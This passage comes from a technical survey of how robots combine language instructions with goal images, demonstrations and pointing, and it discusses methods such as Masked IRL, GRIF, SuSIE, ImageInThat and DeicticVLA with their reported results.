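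3. The program learns a reward from the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning. It adds a penalty whenever the reward depends on a number that the mask marks as irrelevant.
4. The robot chooses the path with the highest total reward.

If *r*(*s* | ℓ) is the reward for state *s* under instruction ℓ, the penalty is

*L*_mask = Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − *m*ⱼ) | *r*(*s*⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − *r*(*s* | ℓ) |,

where *s*⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with random noise added to its *j*th number. If shifting the laptop changes the reward by 0.3 when the instruction concerns only the table, the penalty grows by 0.3. The program minimises *L*_IRL + λ*L*_mask, in which *L*_IRL measures how poorly the reward explains the demonstrations and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

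A penalty lets strong evidence from the demonstrations outweigh a wrong mark from the language model. Setting every irrelevant number to zero is simpler, but if the language model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the reward can never depend on it, however clearly the demonstrations avoid the laptop. Hwang and colleagues tested both versions in simulation. With perfect masks, both did better than a method that simply gave the instruction to the reward model. When the masks came from the language model, the penalty version kept its advantage, but the zeroing version did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. The method without masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match the penalty version.

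The researchers also measured the masks' precision and recall. Precision is the share of marked numbers that were important, and recall is the share of important numbers that the model marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then completed from the demonstration | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Completing the instruction removed many wrong marks but also a few right ones. In a success check, it would therefore probably reduce false rejections but slightly raise the risk of ignoring something the person cares about.

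The language model found the right completion in 76.4% of cases. With completed instructions, the learned reward picked the better of two paths 21.4% more often than the method without masks did with vague instructions. This figure somewhat overstates the gain, because Hwang and colleagues ran the completion step five times and trained on the most accurate set. Each vague instruction also concerned only one feature. On a real arm with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the gap between the robot's chosen path and the best available path was 44.8% smaller than with the method without masks. With perfect masks the gap was 59.4% smaller, so the language model's errors still reduced the benefit.

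All of these preferences concern the path, since the mug's destination was fixed. The method could in principle also apply to final scenes, where the mask could keep the positions of the mug and the plate and leave out the napkin. The handle would be a harder test than the laptop, because a language model has good reason to expect that people care about coffee near a laptop but much less basis for judging whether they care about a mug's handle.

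*Masked IRL* builds on ALGAE, a method Peng, Li and colleagues introduced in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024). In ALGAE, a language model compares a demonstration with the robot's best path so far, names one feature that might explain the difference and writes code to measure it. Inverse reinforcement learning then sets the feature's weight, and the cycle repeats if the robot's path still differs too much from the demonstration. When the destination changed, a simulated arm that had to keep a cup away from a laptop scored 0.90 with ALGAE, on a scale from 0 (the worst path) to 1 (the best). It scored 0.63 when the language model chose both the features and their weights without seeing a demonstration. When the arm had to keep away from a person, ALGAE scored 0.66 and the language model alone scored 0.67. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE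 works only where the language model's priors match the behaviour the user wants.

### Matching sentences to changes between pictures

The methods described so far keep the two forms separate. Other methods convert one into the other, often because people can easily give sentences and robots can easily learn from pictures.

*Goal representations for instruction following* (He and Myers, 2023) describes GRIF, which converts instructions and goal images into the same kind of embedding. One encoder takes the instruction, and another takes the starting image together with the goal image. Training pulls the two embeddings together when they describe the same task and pushes them apart otherwise. A single policy then works from either embedding. This let the researchers use all their recordings, 7,000 with instructions and 47,000 without.

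The starting picture matters because instructions usually describe a change. "Put the spoon on the towel" describes the main difference between the starting and finished pictures, but not everything in the finished one. At first the encoders matched sentences to pictures of the same scene, whatever the task. Myers and He prevented this by drawing up to half of the mismatched examples from the same scene, so that the encoders had to distinguish tasks within it.

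GRIF generalised best of the methods compared on 15 real-world tasks across three scenes. A policy trained only on the recordings that had instructions controlled the robot too poorly to complete any of the tasks.

The embedding of the two pictures has to match the embedding of a sentence, so it can omit most of what the pictures contain. If the training sentences never mention the handle or the napkin, training does little to make the embedding include them. Omitting them would prevent many of the false rejections a photograph usually causes. But the sentences seldom mention centimetres either, so the embedding may also omit the photographed distance of 17 cm. A check built from these embeddings would then accept much the same states for her photograph as for the words "to the right of the plate". GRIF also performs poorly on instructions such as "pour the water slowly", because two pictures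 can't show how fast the robot poured.

### Generating a picture from a sentence

A program can also turn the sentence into a goal image. SuSIE, an early system from *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023), uses two models. An image-editing model takes the robot's current view and the instruction and produces a picture of how the scene should look a little later. A policy trained on goal images then moves the robot towards that picture. The image-editing model can learn from internet pictures and text and from videos of people, so only the policy needs recordings of a robot.

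Several recent systems work similarly. *GIFT* (2026) uses an image model to generate two pictures side by side, with the robot's current view on the left and the same scene after the task on the right. *π0.7* (2026) gives its policy both words and a generated picture of the near future, because "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the gripper should grasp the handle.

*Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) compares policies that work from generated goal images with policies that work from text alone. The images gave better results whether the robot had to complete one task or as many as five in a row. The study also ranked image generators by editing quality and by how often a robot succeeded with their pictures, and the two rankings didn't match. Robots succeeded more often when the picture followed the instruction faithfully, for example by showing a mug in the right place, and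 photographic realism didn't matter.

These results don't show that a generated picture describes what the person wants better than her sentence does. The generator has only her sentence, the current view and its general knowledge of what scenes look like, so any further detail in the picture is a guess. The guess may still help a policy, since the robot has to put the mug somewhere and the picture shows a specific place.

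The same guess can do harm in a success check. "Next to the plate" allows 1,348 cm² of positions, and the generated picture shows one of them. A check that requires the mug to be within 2 cm of the pictured place accepts at most 12.6 cm², or about 0.9% of what the sentence allows. A robot that puts the mug on the other side of the plate has followed the sentence but fails the check. If the generator is equally likely to choose any position the sentence allows, the pictured mug has only a 4.5% chance of being somewhere the person wants it. The generator will probably do better than that because generators learn from pictures of ordinary tables, but this may not help if her neighbour's table is unusual.

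Generating more pictures and accepting a match with any of them would be a slow fix, because covering the whole ring would take more than a hundred, even if none of the accepted discs overlapped. A better option is to use the picture as an example of the change, as Liu and colleagues do. Their "after" picture also comes from a generator, which they adapt to each task with three to five recordings of success. The generator starts from the robot's actual first view, and they prompt the model to ignore the exact position.

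*ImageWAM* (2026) predicts the robot's movements from an image-editing model's internal representations of the current view and the instruction, without producing a goal image. This may suit a policy, but a person then has no picture to inspect before the robot starts.

### Editing a picture of the scene

The user can edit the picture herself, so that she makes the choice instead of the generator. *ImageInThat* (Mahadevan, Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface in which the user drags objects around a picture of a kitchen and clicks on cupboards to open or close them. Each change adds a picture to a timeline, and a language model writes a caption for it.

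The captions are needed because a flat picture can be ambiguous. If the user drags an orange onto a bowl, the orange may be inside the bowl or in front of it. The caption "Move the orange from the counter into the bowl" shows her how the system has interpreted her edit. If the interpretation is wrong, she can change the caption, and the picture changes to match. She can also type an instruction and let the system edit the picture.

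Ten people used the interface to give instructions for four simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting food away in a pantry. They also did the tasks with a version in which they typed every step.

| Measure, average per task | Editing pictures | Typing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 110.8 s | 363.9 s |
| All errors | 2.26 | 2.55 |
| Missing steps | 1.26 | 2.00 |
| Confidence that a robot would understand (out of 7) | 6.42 | 4.71 |

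The differences in time, missing steps and confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in total errors was not. One participant compared typing to blindfolded chess because it required imagining the kitchen after every step. Participants also wrote long descriptions to tell similar objects apart, which they didn't need to do with pictures.

The study doesn't test the combination of forms, because Mahadevan and colleagues switched off the captions and the typed edits to compare pictures with text fairly. They also acknowledge that typing every step is close to the worst case for language, since people would normally say "wash the dishes" and leave the steps to the robot. The errors are departures from a list of steps that two experimenters prepared, so they don't show whether a robot would have ended in a state the participant wanted.

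In a smaller test without the captions, Mahadevan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the edited pictures and data about the scene and asked it to write code for the robot, ten times for each of four tasks. It succeeded ten times on each of the two simpler tasks, eight times on the third and seven on the fourth. The third task was to put a bowl in the sink, place an orange in it and wash the orange. In six of the ten runs, the code also moved a second orange into a second bowl, which nobody had asked for. At least four of the eight runs counted as successes therefore included the extra move, and they would have failed Batra and colleagues' no-harm test. The model had picked up differences between the pictures that weren't part of the task, and it didn't have the captions that named the intended change.

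### Pointing while speaking

A person can point and say "this one" instead of describing an object at length. In *DeicticVLA* (Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), the user taps objects in a picture from the robot's camera. A segmentation program outlines the tapped object and follows it as it moves, and the policy receives the outline along with the words. The same policy also accepts words alone or pointing alone. When the user only points, the policy receives a fixed sentence that doesn't mention the task.

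The researchers tested the policy on a real arm with three tasks: picking up one of six blocks, putting a block into one of several identical bowls, and putting a soft toy into a basket. They compared it with a policy trained only on words. The table pools their published counts.

| Test | Attempts | Words, policy trained only on words | Words, shared policy | Pointing with words | Pointing alone |
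|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordings and objects from training | 79 | 71% | 48% | 68% | 62% |
| New wordings, such as "the leftmost bowl" | 67 | 18% | 19% | 75% | 79% |
| New tablecloth | 40 | 65% | 60% | 88% | 90% |
| New toys | 36 | 56% | 47% | 97% | 97% |
| All | 222 | 51% | 41% | 78% | 78% |

Pointing helped greatly with unfamiliar wordings and objects. But "the leftmost bowl" is unambiguous, so these gains came from the policy's inability to use a clear description. When the wording was familiar, the policy trained only on words did as well as pointing or slightly better. Training the shared policy to accept pointing also made it worse at following words.

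Adding words to pointing made almost no difference overall, with 174 successes against 173. In these tasks, once the user had tapped a toy and a basket, "put this into there" only described what the robot would probably do anyway. Words matter more when the user needs to express something that a tap can't. Yanagida and colleagues give the examples "all the red blocks" and "any vegetable". In their simulated tests, the user could also tap one object to identify another, as in "the bowl next to this", where the tap picks out the reference object and the words give the relation.

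For the mug, the person could tap the plate and say "to the right of this". The tap would identify the plate, but leave unclear how far away the mug may be and whose right she means. Tapping the bare cloth beside the plate would probably be worse, because the segmentation program outlines whole objects and might mark the entire tablecloth as the destination.

The policy could also fail to use a valid outline. In a simulated test with eight identical bowls, it often took the wrong one. When the user only pointed, red boxes around the right bowl and its destination raised success by 11 points, while the three other ways of showing the outlines raised it by less than 6. Yanagida and colleagues later used one of those three on the real arm. When the user instead marked a reference object and described the bowl's place in words, a red box around that object raised success by 16 points, while the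 other three methods raised it by less than 4.

### When the two forms disagree

Suppose the person asks for the mug to be placed to the right of the plate, but her photograph shows it on the left. If the final state must match both, no state can pass and every robot fails. Without looking at the photograph, nobody could tell whether the 0% success rate came from contradictory goals or a bad robot.

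Most of the systems above settle such conflicts by a rule their designers fixed in advance. In Liu and colleagues' check, the prompt states that the second picture shows the task completed. If the video generator has drawn a valve that is still open, the model receives the instruction "close the valve" with a wrong example of a closed valve. *Masked IRL* settles conflicts between demonstrations and masks through the weight λ. The neighbour who wants his handle turned might say only "put the mug to the right of the plate", and a language model would then probably mark the handle as irrelevant. Whether his recordings could override that mark depends on the value of λ, which he has never seen.

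Policies that receive a sentence and a picture together have no explicit rule for what to do when the two conflict, so their behavior depends on their training. *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports such a conflict in a system that keeps the full instruction beside each generated picture. When the robot had moved on to the next part of a task, the generator sometimes drew the previous part's goal again, which sent the robot back to work it had already finished. The instruction was still correct, but it covered the whole task and didn't indicate which part came next. The researchers corrected this by changing which goal picture the generator learned to produce near the end of each part.

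Yanagida and colleagues didn't test contradictory inputs, such as tapping the blue block while asking for the red one. Their combined instructions use the phrase "this block" without naming a colour, so such contradictions are less likely, but a mistaken tap can't be detected from the words. In Mahadevan and colleagues' interface, changing the caption also changes the picture, so the user can see the result and correct it before the robot moves.

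Sometimes a disagreement also shows how to interpret one of the forms. Suppose the robot's camera faces the person across the table. She has asked for the mug to the right of the plate, but the robot's picture of her finished table shows it on the left. The request and the picture contradict each other if "right" means the camera's right, but agree if it means hers. By looking for a reading that makes both true, the robot can recover the viewpoint she left out, much as Hwang and colleagues' system uses a demonstration to work out what "Stay away" refers to. If no reading fits, or several do, the robot can show her the picture and ask.
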